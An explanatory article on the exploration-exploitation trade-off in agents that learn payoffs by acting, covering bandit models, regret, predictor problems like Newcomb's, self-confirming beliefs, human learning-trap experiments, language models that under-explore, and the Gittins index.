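# Exploration and exploitation in agents that learn their payoffs by acting

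## What does it mean to learn payoffs only by acting?

In the exploration-exploitation problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose payoffs it does not know, and it learns an action's payoff only by taking that action. The agent may be a doctor choosing between drugs, a shop setting a price or a program placing advertisements. Each choice brings in a payoff and also determines what the agent will know the next time it chooses. The mathematical study of the problem goes back to 1933. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the original application was the design of medical trials that yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

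An agent that takes only the actions it expects to gain from never tests the ones it has judged to be poor, so a mistaken low estimate can persist indefinitely. The usual remedy is to try those actions anyway. But if something in the environment predicts what the agent will do and responds to the prediction, an action taken as a trial may have a different payoff from the same action chosen after deliberation, and the agent then draws the wrong conclusion from the trial.

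### One choice, one payoff

The standard model is the bandit problem. Its name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. In the basic version, the agent has a fixed set of actions and a fixed number of rounds. In each round it picks one action, sees its payoff and revises its estimate for that action, but learns nothing about the others.

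The simplest estimate is the average of the payoffs seen so far. If an action has now paid out *n* times, the agent can update the average without storing the whole history:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \frac{\text{latest payoff} - \text{old estimate}}{n}$$

If an agent estimates an action's payoff by averaging, payoffs of +1, −1 and +1 give an estimate of 1/3, and a fourth payoff of −1 lowers it to 0. The estimate for an action the agent doesn't take stays the same.

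Some agents can also learn the payoffs of actions they did not take. Someone who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella knows by evening whether it rained, so she can work out how she would have fared with the umbrella and without it. A forecaster who listens to several experts is in the same position, as *Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Graph-Structured Feedback* (2014) points out, because at the end of the day she sees how well each of them did, including the ones she ignored. An agent that sees the state of the world after acting can compute the payoff every available action would have given, a condition that *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) calls state feedback.

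Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes two protocols that differ in what the learner observes. With full feedback, the learner sees the payoff of every action, while with bandit feedback it sees only the payoff of the action it took.

In many cases, an agent learns something, but not everything, about the payoffs of actions it didn't take. Slivkins gives the example of a shop that offers each customer one price. A customer who buys at $10 would also have bought at $8, and one who refuses at $10 would also have refused at $12, so the shop learns something about prices it didn't offer. It learns less than an investor, who can see the day's change in every stock, but more than a news site, for which a click on one headline is no evidence about the headlines it didn't show.

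### A risky action, good or bad

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe action always pays 0. The risky action pays +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails. It is either good or bad, and this never changes, but the agent does not know which it is. If it is good, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and pays 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 on average. If it is bad, it succeeds with probability 0.3 and pays 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average.

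Suppose the agent knows these numbers and gives probability *p* to the action being good. Its estimate of the risky payoff is then

$$0.6p - 0.4(1-p) = p - 0.4$$

so the risky action looks worth taking exactly when *p* is above 0.4. At even odds the estimate is +0.1. One success from there lifts *p* to 8/11, or about 0.73, and the estimate to about +0.33. One failure drops *p* to 2/9, about 0.22, and the estimate to about −0.18. Neither settles the matter, since a good action still fails one time in five and a bad one succeeds three times in ten.

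Taking the safe action leaves *p* unchanged, because the agent already knows that it pays 0. Only the risky action gives the agent new information. Learning theorists study a similar problem called "apple tasting". *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) describes a shopper who learns whether an apple is good only by eating it. Passing over a good apple counts as a mistake, just as eating a bad one does, but the shopper never finds out that the apple was good. The paper's practical example is a company that reads job applications and then decides whom to interview. Interviews cost more than reading and reveal more, and the company has to choose them partly to learn which applications are promising.

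The example makes three simplifying assumptions. Successes and failures are independent from round to round, so a streak of successes doesn't make another success more likely. A failed trial loses one unit and does no lasting damage. The risky action also has the same chance of success and the same payoffs whether the agent takes it because it expects to gain, to learn more, or by accident.

### The vocabulary

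Exploitation means choosing the action that currently has the highest estimated payoff. At *p* = 0.5 the agent estimates the risky action at +0.1 and the safe one at 0, so taking the risk is exploitation. Exploration means choosing an action for what it may reveal, although another has a higher estimated payoff. At *p* = 0.3 the estimate is −0.1, and an agent that takes the risky action anyway, to see how it turns out, is exploring. Note that the exploiting agent at *p* = 0.5 learns something too. It just isn't paying anything, by its own lights, for the lesson. (The literature is looser here: Slivkins uses "explore" for trying out different actions to acquire information, and his simplest algorithm does so before it has any estimates to go against.)

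A greedy agent always exploits. At *p* = 0.3 it takes the safe action, learns nothing from it, and so takes it again in the next round. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the greedy approach as an exploration-free strategy that risks sampling the best action only once.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Take the risky action if *p* is above 0.4, otherwise the safe one" is a policy, and so is "take the risky action one time in ten, whatever has happened". A situation can include information beyond the agent's own record. For example, a news site may know a reader's location before it picks a headline, so it can learn which headline to show to readers in each location.

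Regret is the total payoff lost by comparison with always taking the best action. The word has nothing to do with feeling. Slivkins writes it, for *T* rounds, as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

where μ* is the average payoff of the best action and μ(aₜ) the average payoff of the action taken in round *t*. If the risky action is good, a hundred safe rounds add up to a regret of 60, although the agent has not suffered a single visible loss. If it is bad, ten trials add up to a regret of 4, and the agent feels most of that directly.

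Regret also measures how much the missing feedback matters. Suppose payoffs come from fixed distributions and an agent always picks the action with the best average so far. If it sees the payoffs of all actions, its regret stays below a fixed bound however long it runs. With bandit feedback, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) reports.

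Epsilon-exploration, which bandit theorists usually call "epsilon-greedy", means acting at random with a small probability epsilon and exploiting otherwise. With epsilon at 0.1 and two actions, the agent picks at random in about one round out of ten, so it tries even an action with a low estimate about once in twenty rounds. In general, as Hartline notes, the agent chooses each of *k* actions with probability at least epsilon divided by *k*. In the example, if the risky action is bad and the agent has learned this, further trials lower its average payoff by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per round.

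### When the environment forecasts the choice

A slot machine's payoffs don't depend on why someone pulls the lever, but other agents often care about the reasons for an action. A predictor is a part of the environment that forecasts the agent's choice and sets payoffs based on that forecast.

The worst-case environments that theorists use to test learning algorithms act as crude predictors. Hartline proves that every deterministic algorithm does badly in some environment, even with full feedback. Because what has happened so far determines the algorithm's next choice, an environment can put a payoff of 0 on that action and 1 on all the others. The algorithm earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half the maximum. His remedy is to randomize, which works because the environment in his model may know the algorithm but cannot predict its random choices.

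The best-known predictor comes from Newcomb's problem in philosophy. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. The agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If it forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside; otherwise it left the box empty. The agent knows all this.

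| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by its expected payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes that action. If the agent is 95% confident in the forecast, taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both has an expected payoff of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so the theory recommends taking one box.

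Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it would cause, ignoring any good outcomes it merely indicates. The contents of the opaque box are settled before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, whatever probability the agent assigns to the million being there.

The 95% calculation comes from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which states the amounts in pounds. The two theories disagree even if the predictor is much less accurate than that. If its accuracy is *q* for both kinds of choice, the evidential value of taking one box is 1,000,000*q* and that of taking two is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*. Taking one box therefore has the higher evidential value when *q* exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

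Philosophers have disagreed about the case for over fifty years. Those who favour one box argue that money is the only goal, and that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Those who favour two boxes ask what a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise. She would say to take both whether it was full or empty, so the agent may as well do that without hearing from her. On this view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor offered them better options, much as business-class passengers are richer than the rest of the plane but not because of their tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a causal theorist, who favours two boxes, can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, and still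 hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes.

For an agent that learns from repetition, the dispute extends to the definition of regret. An agent that faces the problem a hundred times with a perfect predictor and takes one box every time collects $100,000,000. Hartline measures regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, holding the payoffs of each round as they were. All hundred opaque boxes were full, so two-boxing would have earned $1,000 more per round, and the agent's total regret is $100,000. An agent that took both boxes every time collects only $100,000 but has no regret, since its opaque boxes were empty. If each agent is instead compared with what would have happened under the other policy, including the change in forecasts, the one-boxer has no regret and the two-boxer has a regret of $99,900,000. "Always taking the best action" is a clear standard for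 slot machines, but when forecasts set the payoffs, the standard must also specify what stays fixed when the action changes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the question by defining payoffs only for the options that the agent actually takes.

A predictor can be an ordinary, fallible person, such as an employer who judges character well. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses such an employer to show how a trial can mislead. An applicant for a job as a security guard has to convince an interviewer that he would not steal what he guards. The interviewer can read his character or, if the applicant is a program, its source code. She may fail to predict a theft committed as a random experiment, or may dismiss it as an anomaly not worth punishing, so he may well profit from the experiment. But she would foresee a settled policy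 of theft and hire someone else.

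## Why can a cautious agent stay wrong forever?

Suppose the agent with the safe and the risky action starts out giving probability 0.35 to the risky action being good. Its estimate of the risky payoff is

$$0.35 \times 0.6 - 0.65 \times 0.4 = -0.05$$

A greedy agent therefore takes the safe action, and since that leaves the estimate unchanged, it does the same in every later round. This is the right choice if the risky action is bad, but if the risky action is good, the agent loses 0.6 a round for as long as it runs.

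No single refusal is foolish. On the agent's own probabilities, taking the risk would cost it 0.05 on average in that round. If many agents start at 0.35 and the number is accurate, about two in three of them are right to decline. The trouble is that the agents who are wrong have exactly the same experience as the agents who are right. One success would lift *p* to 0.59 and the estimate to +0.19, so an agent that is wrong may be a single trial away from changing its mind. (Whether the trial is worth its cost depends on how many rounds are left, which a greedy agent ignores.)

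### A stricter rule

Suppose a more cautious agent takes the risky action only when it is at least 90% confident that the action's average payoff is positive. In the example, the average is positive only if the action is good, so *p* must be at least 0.9. At *p* = 0.5, the estimated payoff is +0.1, so a greedy agent takes the action. The more cautious agent declines, learns nothing, and so keeps declining. Three successes in a row would raise its *p* from 0.5 to 0.95 (two would raise it only to 0.88), but it can't observe any successes without taking the action.

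The stricter agent at 0.5 and the greedy agent at 0.35 both always take the safe action, but for different reasons. The greedy agent's estimate is too low, and it would take the risk if someone corrected the estimate. The stricter agent already expects to gain 0.1 a round from the risk and declines anyway. Even if it starts at exactly 0.9 and takes the risk, one failure drops *p* to 0.72, and it stops while still expecting to gain 0.32 a round.

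A confidence threshold makes sense for an agent whose evidence doesn't depend on its own actions. A hospital can refuse to adopt a drug until it is 90% sure the drug helps, because other people run the trials. If the hospital's only evidence came from drugs it had already adopted, it would never adopt a new one unless it had been 90% sure from the start.

### Why the errors run one way

A greedy agent that starts at *p* = 0.5 does try the risky action, and what happens next depends on whether its estimate is too high or too low.

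If the action is bad, the estimate of +0.1 is too high. The agent keeps taking the action while the estimate stays positive, but seven trials in ten fail, so eventually the estimate falls below zero and the agent stops. On average, this takes about two trials, and the agent loses about 0.8 in total. After that, it makes the right choice in every round.

If the action is good, its true average is +0.6, so the estimate of +0.1 is too low. The first trial still fails 20% of the time, and when it does, *p* falls to 0.22 and the agent stops for good. After a success and then a failure, *p* would be 0.43 and the agent would keep trying, but an agent that fails first stops before it can see a success. Later failures can also make the agent stop. In total, it abandons a good action about 31% of the time, and nearly all of that risk (28 percentage points) falls within the first four trials.

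When the agent's estimate for an action is too high, it tries the action and corrects the estimate, losing about 0.8 once. But if its estimate for a good action falls below zero, it stops trying that action and forgoes 0.6 every round from then on.

### Self-confirming beliefs

Economists met the same problem in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to what she believes the others will do, and her beliefs are correct. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, weakened the second condition. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players need correct beliefs only about what happens in the game as it is played. A player can stay wrong about how others would respond to a move she never makes, because nothing she observes contradicts her.

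Fudenberg and Kreps (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria*, studied players who forecast each other's moves from past play and, in the long run, maximize their immediate payoffs. These players see only the moves that people make, so they can hold false beliefs about the rest of the game indefinitely.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions" and give the example of a policy maker who chooses high or low inflation. The public's response determines unemployment. She gets 2 if unemployment is low and another 1 if inflation is low. Unemployment will in fact be low whatever she does, so low inflation would give her 3. But she believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, which would leave her with 1. So she chooses high inflation, sees low unemployment, just as she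 expected, and gets 2. (The paper gives her payoff as 1, but its own numbers add up to 2.) Her belief persists because she never observes what happens when inflation is low. An agent that predicts its own choices can also sustain a false belief through the prediction itself.

The example simplifies a model by Sargent, Williams and Zha, who argue that a fixed misperception of this kind can't explain American inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. In their model, policy makers gradually learn from the data.

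The economist Robert Lucas described the opposite mistake in what is now called the Lucas critique. A government sees a pattern in its data, wrongly assumes that the pattern will survive a change of policy, and adopts a bad policy, which then visibly fails. Fudenberg and Levine compared the two mistakes in a bandit problem with the same payoffs as the running example. Their agent plans ahead instead of acting greedily, and the weight it gives to what a trial might teach it depends on how much it cares about later rounds. They simulated each case 10,000 times and measured the share of time the agent spent on the truly better action, counting later rounds for less.

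| Risky action's true average | Agent's initial estimate | Share of time on the better action, if each round counts half as much as the last | Same, if each round counts nine-tenths as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.102 | 0.392 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.000 | 0.506 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.061 | 0.475 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The impatient agent never tries an action that it underestimates. The more patient agent tries the action if it is only mildly pessimistic about it. It then does better than an agent that overestimated a bad action, because the action it tries in order to learn is also the best one. But if the initial estimate is as low as −0.5, even the more patient agent never tries the action, although the action would pay +0.5 on average.

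Some data about the untried option may not help either. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to a foreign investor. With monopolies in both, total welfare is 3 per country. With monopolies in neither, it would be 4, because the investor would still invest. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor then puts everything into the other country. In the agency's data, refusing a monopoly therefore yields 0, but this is true only when one country refuses alone. However many of these cases the agency sees, it doesn't learn what would happen if both countries refused.

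Some evidence suggests that these errors are large in practice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine separate the losses that players could recognize from what they had seen from the losses they could have discovered only by trying something else. Responders who reject a low offer know how much they are giving up, but proposers don't know what a lower offer would have brought them. The proposers' hidden losses were three to five times as large as the responders' known losses. The proposers may still have been rational, because subjects usually play only ten or so rounds and need several to learn how often people reject a particular offer, so experimenting may not have been worth the money they would have risked.

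### The hot stove effect

Organizational researchers and psychologists call the trap the "hot stove effect", after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and resist change. They pointed to the habit of repeating whatever has worked, rather than to the usual explanations of personality or culture.

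The running example shows how that habit can look like a dislike of risk. Suppose two actions both pay 0.6 on average. One pays exactly 0.6 every time, and the other is the good risky action, which pays +1 or −1. A learner that is indifferent to risk tries both, keeps a running average for each, and permanently drops an action if its average falls below 0. It never drops the steady action, but it drops the risky one with probability 1/4, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes when successes are four times as likely. Someone who watched many such learners would see them drift towards the steady action and might conclude that they disliked risk.

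Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who don't abandon an action they think is inferior, but take it less often. Suppose a learner tries the good risky action once, then nine more times if it succeeded but only once more if it failed. After a success, its final average will be 0.64 in expectation. After a failure, it will be −0.2, because only one further trial dilutes the bad start. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.47, well below the true 0.6. With nine further trials in both cases, the expected average would have been exactly 0.6, so the estimate is too low only because the learner takes fewer trials after a failure.

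### People and dangerous bees

An agent can fall into the trap without bad luck. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, built a task in which an action's payoff never varied and people still got stuck. They recruited 101 people online to play beekeepers. In each round, a participant saw a cartoon bee from a new hive and chose whether to harvest its honey. The bees differed in four features (legs, body pattern, wings and antennae), each with two versions, which gave 16 varieties. Only two of the features mattered, and the quarter of the varieties with one particular combination of those two were dangerous. Harvesting from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding the hive paid nothing.

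Harvesting everywhere loses a cent a round on average, so participants had to be selective. A tempting shortcut is to rely on only one of the two relevant features, such as stripes, and avoid every striped bee. Someone who does this never gets stung again, but she also passes up a third of the friendly hives and never learns that they are friendly, because she doesn't visit them.

Half of the design tested this directly. One group learned what was in a hive only by harvesting it, while the other also learned about the hives it avoided. After 64 rounds, both groups took a test without feedback. The group that saw every hive's contents chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the group that saw only what it harvested. Following a one-feature rule perfectly would give 75%.

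The type of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. Rich and Gureckis scored how closely each person's choices matched whichever one-feature rule fit them better. The group with full feedback averaged 0.74, about what a person using the correct two-feature rule would get, and the group with limited feedback averaged 0.83. The limited-feedback group also thought that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2% in the full-feedback group and a true figure of 25%, though the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The groups didn't differ significantly in the points they earned on the test, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested almost every hive and lost points on the dangerous ones.

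The limited-feedback group also had less information, so Rich and Gureckis used a computer model of category learning to test whether that alone could explain the result. The model got stuck on a wrong rule when it received payoffs only for the hives it harvested, but not when it received the same number of payoffs for hives picked at random. It got stuck because it never received payoffs for the particular hives that would have contradicted its rule. It also avoided getting stuck if it couldn't learn to ignore features, so in the simulations the problem required both selective attention and choice-dependent feedback.

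In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) followed this up with a series of experiments in which people kept falling into the trap despite several changes meant to prevent it. The result held up when Ostrowski and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 2023. The groups' use of one-feature rules differed by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for Rich and Gureckis. Liu and colleagues (2025) report that people who have settled on a simple rule also tend to miss later changes in the payoffs, as one would expect if they have stopped exploring.

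*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports studies in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its true structure better. Exploring can mean lower payoffs along the way, so the adults were not necessarily making a mistake by exploring less.

Rich and Gureckis acknowledge that the simpler version of the hot stove effect, with one uncertain option and some bad luck, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Their own participants who could learn only by harvesting explored at first but stopped too early. In the first 16 rounds, they harvested more than participants who saw everything, presumably because they wanted the information.

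### Language models that stop looking

Language models can also stop exploring too early. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave bandit problems to Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room with coloured buttons, listed the payoffs so far and asked which button to press next. The researchers ran 64 problems of 50 rounds each and counted how many of the buttons a model ever pressed.

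When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the smallest tried 40% of the ten buttons and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models tried few new buttons after the first ten rounds, although forty rounds remained. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. If the untried buttons are a random selection, a model that tries 65% of the buttons misses the best one about a third of the time.

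This differs a little from the greedy agent at *p* = 0.35, which has a definite low estimate for the action it avoids. Gemma2 had no record for the buttons it ignored and settled on the best of the few it had tried. The smallest model also had a cruder tendency to copy its prompt. When the researchers repeated one action many times in the prompt, the model chose that action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. For the largest model, the figure was 14%.

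The largest model usually failed to act on its own correct reasoning about how to explore. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out a standard bandit algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which scores each action by its average payoff plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The model then had to calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. When the reasoning was right, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

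The best fix was to try every button once at the start. The largest model then performed almost as well as UCB, so it could choose sensibly once it had the information. Reinforcement learning on the smallest model's own written reasoning also helped, raising the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. An extra reward during training for pressing an untried button raised that share from 50% to 70%.

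These models are small by 2026 standards, and Schmied and colleagues didn't test frontier models. They also note that 50 rounds are too few for twenty buttons. With so little time, leaving some untried may be sensible, and the larger models did lose less than UCB in the twenty-button case, so the ten-button results are better evidence of a real failure.

In the usual bandit problem an action's name is irrelevant, but a language model has associations with almost any word. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, varied the labels on the actions and found that informative labels made models explore less and exploit more. This improved their performance when the labels matched the payoffs and severely damaged it when they didn't. A language model can therefore underestimate an action because of its name, before seeing any payoffs.

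## When is it worth taking a loss in order to learn?

The greedy agent that gives the risky action a 0.35 chance of being good refuses to try it because it considers only the current round. An agent that also counts later rounds can calculate what one trial would be worth to it:

1. The trial costs 0.05 on average, since the estimated payoff is 0.35 − 0.4.
2. It succeeds with probability 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.475.
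3. A success raises *p* to 0.28/0.475, or about 0.59, and the estimate to about +0.19. The agent then prefers the risky action.
4. A failure lowers *p* to 0.07/0.525, or about 0.13, and the estimate to about −0.27. The agent then goes back to the safe action and gets 0.
5. In each later round, the agent therefore expects 0.475 × 0.19 + 0.525 × 0 = 0.09, where without the trial it would have had 0.

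One later round is enough to make up for the trial, because the gain of 0.09 is larger than the loss of 0.05. With ten rounds in all, the trial is worth at least −0.05 + 9 × 0.09 = 0.76. The exact value is a little higher, because an agent that succeeds at first can still switch options if it fails later.

The gain from a trial comes entirely from the chance that its result will change what the agent does. If *p* is 0.2 or less, one success can't lift it above 0.4, so the agent would choose the safe action whatever happened, and a single trial would only lose. Two trials may still be worth taking, though an agent that considered only whether the next trial would make up its own loss would never start. At *p* = 0.15, the first trial has an expected loss of 0.25. If it succeeds, *p* rises to 0.32, and a second trial has an expected loss of 0.08. If that also succeeds, *p* rises to 0.56 and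 the risky action is worth about 0.16 a round. The agent sees two successes about 17% of the time, so on average the plan loses 0.28 during the trials and gains 0.027 in each round after them. Eleven such rounds make up the loss.

### Information that costs nothing

In the calculation, the agent gives up some payoff to learn. If it were given the result of one trial for free, it would gain 0.09 a round. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff, as calculated from the agent's own probabilities.

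To see why, write EU(*a*) for the expected payoff of action *a*, and EU(*a* | *e*) for its expected payoff after the agent has seen the result *e*. If the agent decides now, it gets

$$\max_a \text{EU}(a) = \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,\text{EU}(a \mid e)$$

If it looks first and then decides, it expects

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \text{EU}(a \mid e)$$

An agent that sees a free result before choosing can't expect a lower payoff than one that chooses now, because it can choose a different action for each possible result, or the same one every time if that is best. It expects a strictly higher payoff if some possible result would make it switch to a better action. At *p* = 0.5, for example, an agent that decides now expects +0.1 from the risky action. With one free result, it takes the action only after a success, which happens 55% of the time and raises the action's expected payoff to 0.33, so it expects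 0.18 overall.

The theorem is about expectations, so a particular result may still mislead the agent. A bad action succeeds three times in ten, and the agent then takes it and loses. The theorem also assumes that the agent will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Leonard Savage with an earlier proof from 1954 and extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a reading from a blurred display.

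The most important assumption, implicit in the first formula, is that an action's payoff is the same whether or not the agent has tested it first. Suppose the risky action is buying from a supplier who allows free tests but charges 0.5 a round more to any customer who tests first. At *p* = 0.5, an agent that buys without testing expects +0.1. If it tests and sees a success, its estimate rises to +0.33, but the surcharge lowers this to −0.17, so it doesn't buy. After a failure it doesn't buy either. Testing therefore loses the agent the 0.1 it could have expected, even though the test was free and accurate. Good's proof is valid, but it doesn't apply here, because gathering information changed the payoffs.

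### The Gittins index

With several unknown actions, the agent has to compare every possible sequence of trials, and the number of sequences grows very quickly. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) quotes Peter Whittle's remark that the problem took up so much of Allied analysts' time during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones published a solution for a large class of cases. They showed that the agent can give each action a score that depends on that action alone, and take the action with the highest score. The score is now called the Gittins index.

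*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) introduces the index with a search problem. An agent has an open box containing a prize of 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. The agent may open as many boxes as it likes but keeps only one prize.

If the agent could open only one more box, box 1 would be better, with an expected result of 11 compared with 10.6 for box 2. But if the box it opens is empty, it can go on to open the other. With that option, starting with box 1 yields 11.3 on average and starting with box 2 yields 11.4, so the agent should open box 2 first, even though it is the worse single choice.

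The index gives this answer without comparing sequences. A closed box's index is the smallest prize in hand that would make opening the box no longer worthwhile. For box 1 it is 12, because a half chance of gaining 2 is worth 1, the cost of opening the box. For box 2 it is 13, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 is also worth 1. The agent opens a box because 13 is more than 10, and it chooses box 2 because 13 is more than 12. As Scully and Terenin put it, the method compares each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

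For an action that pays in every round, the certain alternative is a steady payment per round. Let the discount factor δ be the weight of each round relative to the one before, so that δ = 0.5 means each round counts half as much as the last. The index is then

$$G = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \delta^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \delta^t\right]}$$

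where *r*ₜ is the payoff in round *t* and τ is the round in which the agent stops, under whatever stopping rule it has chosen. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes this as the highest discounted average reward that the agent can get by choosing well when to stop. The freedom to stop is what separates the index from an ordinary estimate. The agent can leave after bad results and stay after good ones, so the average gives more weight to the cases in which the action turns out well.

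In the running example, suppose that *p* = 0.35, δ = 0.5, and the agent stops at the first failure. It plays for an average of 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 discounted rounds if the action is good and 1/(1 − 0.15) = 1.18 if it is bad. Its expected total is 0.35 × 0.6 × 1.67 − 0.65 × 0.4 × 1.18 = 0.044 over 1.35 discounted rounds, or about 0.033 per round. The best rule is to stop only when *p* falls below its starting value. The agent then continues after a failure that follows enough successes, which raises the average to 0.037. Since the safe action's payoff is 0, even an agent this impatient should try the risky one.

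Patience raises the index because a more patient agent gives more weight to the later rounds in which it benefits from a discovery. For four discount factors, the table gives the index at *p* = 0.35, the lowest *p* at which a trial is worthwhile, and the probability that an agent starting at 0.35 eventually abandons the risky action even though that action is good.

| Discount factor | Index at *p* = 0.35 | Lowest *p* worth a trial | Chance of abandoning a good action |
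|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | −0.05 | 0.40 | 100% (never tries it) |
| 0.5 | +0.04 | 0.32 | 41% |
| 0.9 | +0.30 | 0.13 | 14% |
| 0.99 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 2% |

*Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that if an action's payoffs follow a bell curve around an unknown average, greater initial uncertainty about that average never lowers the action's Gittins index. So if two actions have the same estimated payoff, the one the agent knows less about is at least as worth trying.

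### Why one score per action is enough

Surprisingly, an agent can score each action without looking at the others. Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, gave an intuitive proof, roughly as follows. A casino charges a fee for each play. Each action's fee starts at its index, the highest fee at which an agent free to quit at any time would start playing. When bad results would make the agent quit, the casino lowers that action's fee just enough to keep it playing, and never raises it again.

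On these terms, no policy can earn more on average than it pays in fees. An agent that always plays the action with the highest current fee breaks even on average, because it never leaves an action while continuing would be profitable. It also pays the highest fees first, when they count most, so no other policy pays more in total, and therefore none can earn more.

Using index values saves an enormous amount of calculation. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) points out that one table of them works for trials with any number of treatments, because each entry depends only on one treatment's record.

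The theorem has strict conditions. It takes as given the agent's starting probability distribution over what each action might pay. The agent must take one action at a time, and the other actions must stay as they were. Each round must count a fixed fraction as much as the one before, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that values ten rounds equally and then stops. (The box problem has no discounting, but it ends when the agent takes a prize.) With a fixed deadline, the value of learning about an action depends on how many rounds remain, and each round spent on one action leaves fewer for the others.

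In the standard version, the actions must also be independent, so that trying one gives no information about the rest. This is rarely true for employers. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, note that one candidate's performance may be informative about others with similar qualifications, and that two teams with a common member will tend to do well or badly together. They consider the exact problem practically unsolvable in general once there are four or more items, so they study rules of thumb instead. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* replaces independence with a weaker condition, but some such condition is still necessary.

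Small changes to the rules can also make the theorem fail. In the box problem, the agent has to open a box before taking its prize. If it could take a box without opening it, the index policy would no longer always be optimal. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile", though they also give examples where the index does very well without being optimal. The theorem also fails if a predictor changes an action's payoff according to the agent's reasons for taking it, since payoffs must depend only on the action and its own record.

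### Optimal agents that stop learning

The table's last column shows that an agent can follow the optimal policy and still settle permanently on the worse action. With δ = 0.5 and a good risky action, the first trial fails 20% of the time, which leaves *p* at 0.13, below the 0.32 needed to justify another trial. In a further 16% of cases, the agent succeeds once and then fails, which leaves *p* at 0.29. Either way, it returns to the safe action for good. A more patient agent is less likely to do this, but for any discount factor below 1, it stops trying the risky action at some *p* above zero, and enough early failures will bring *p* that low.

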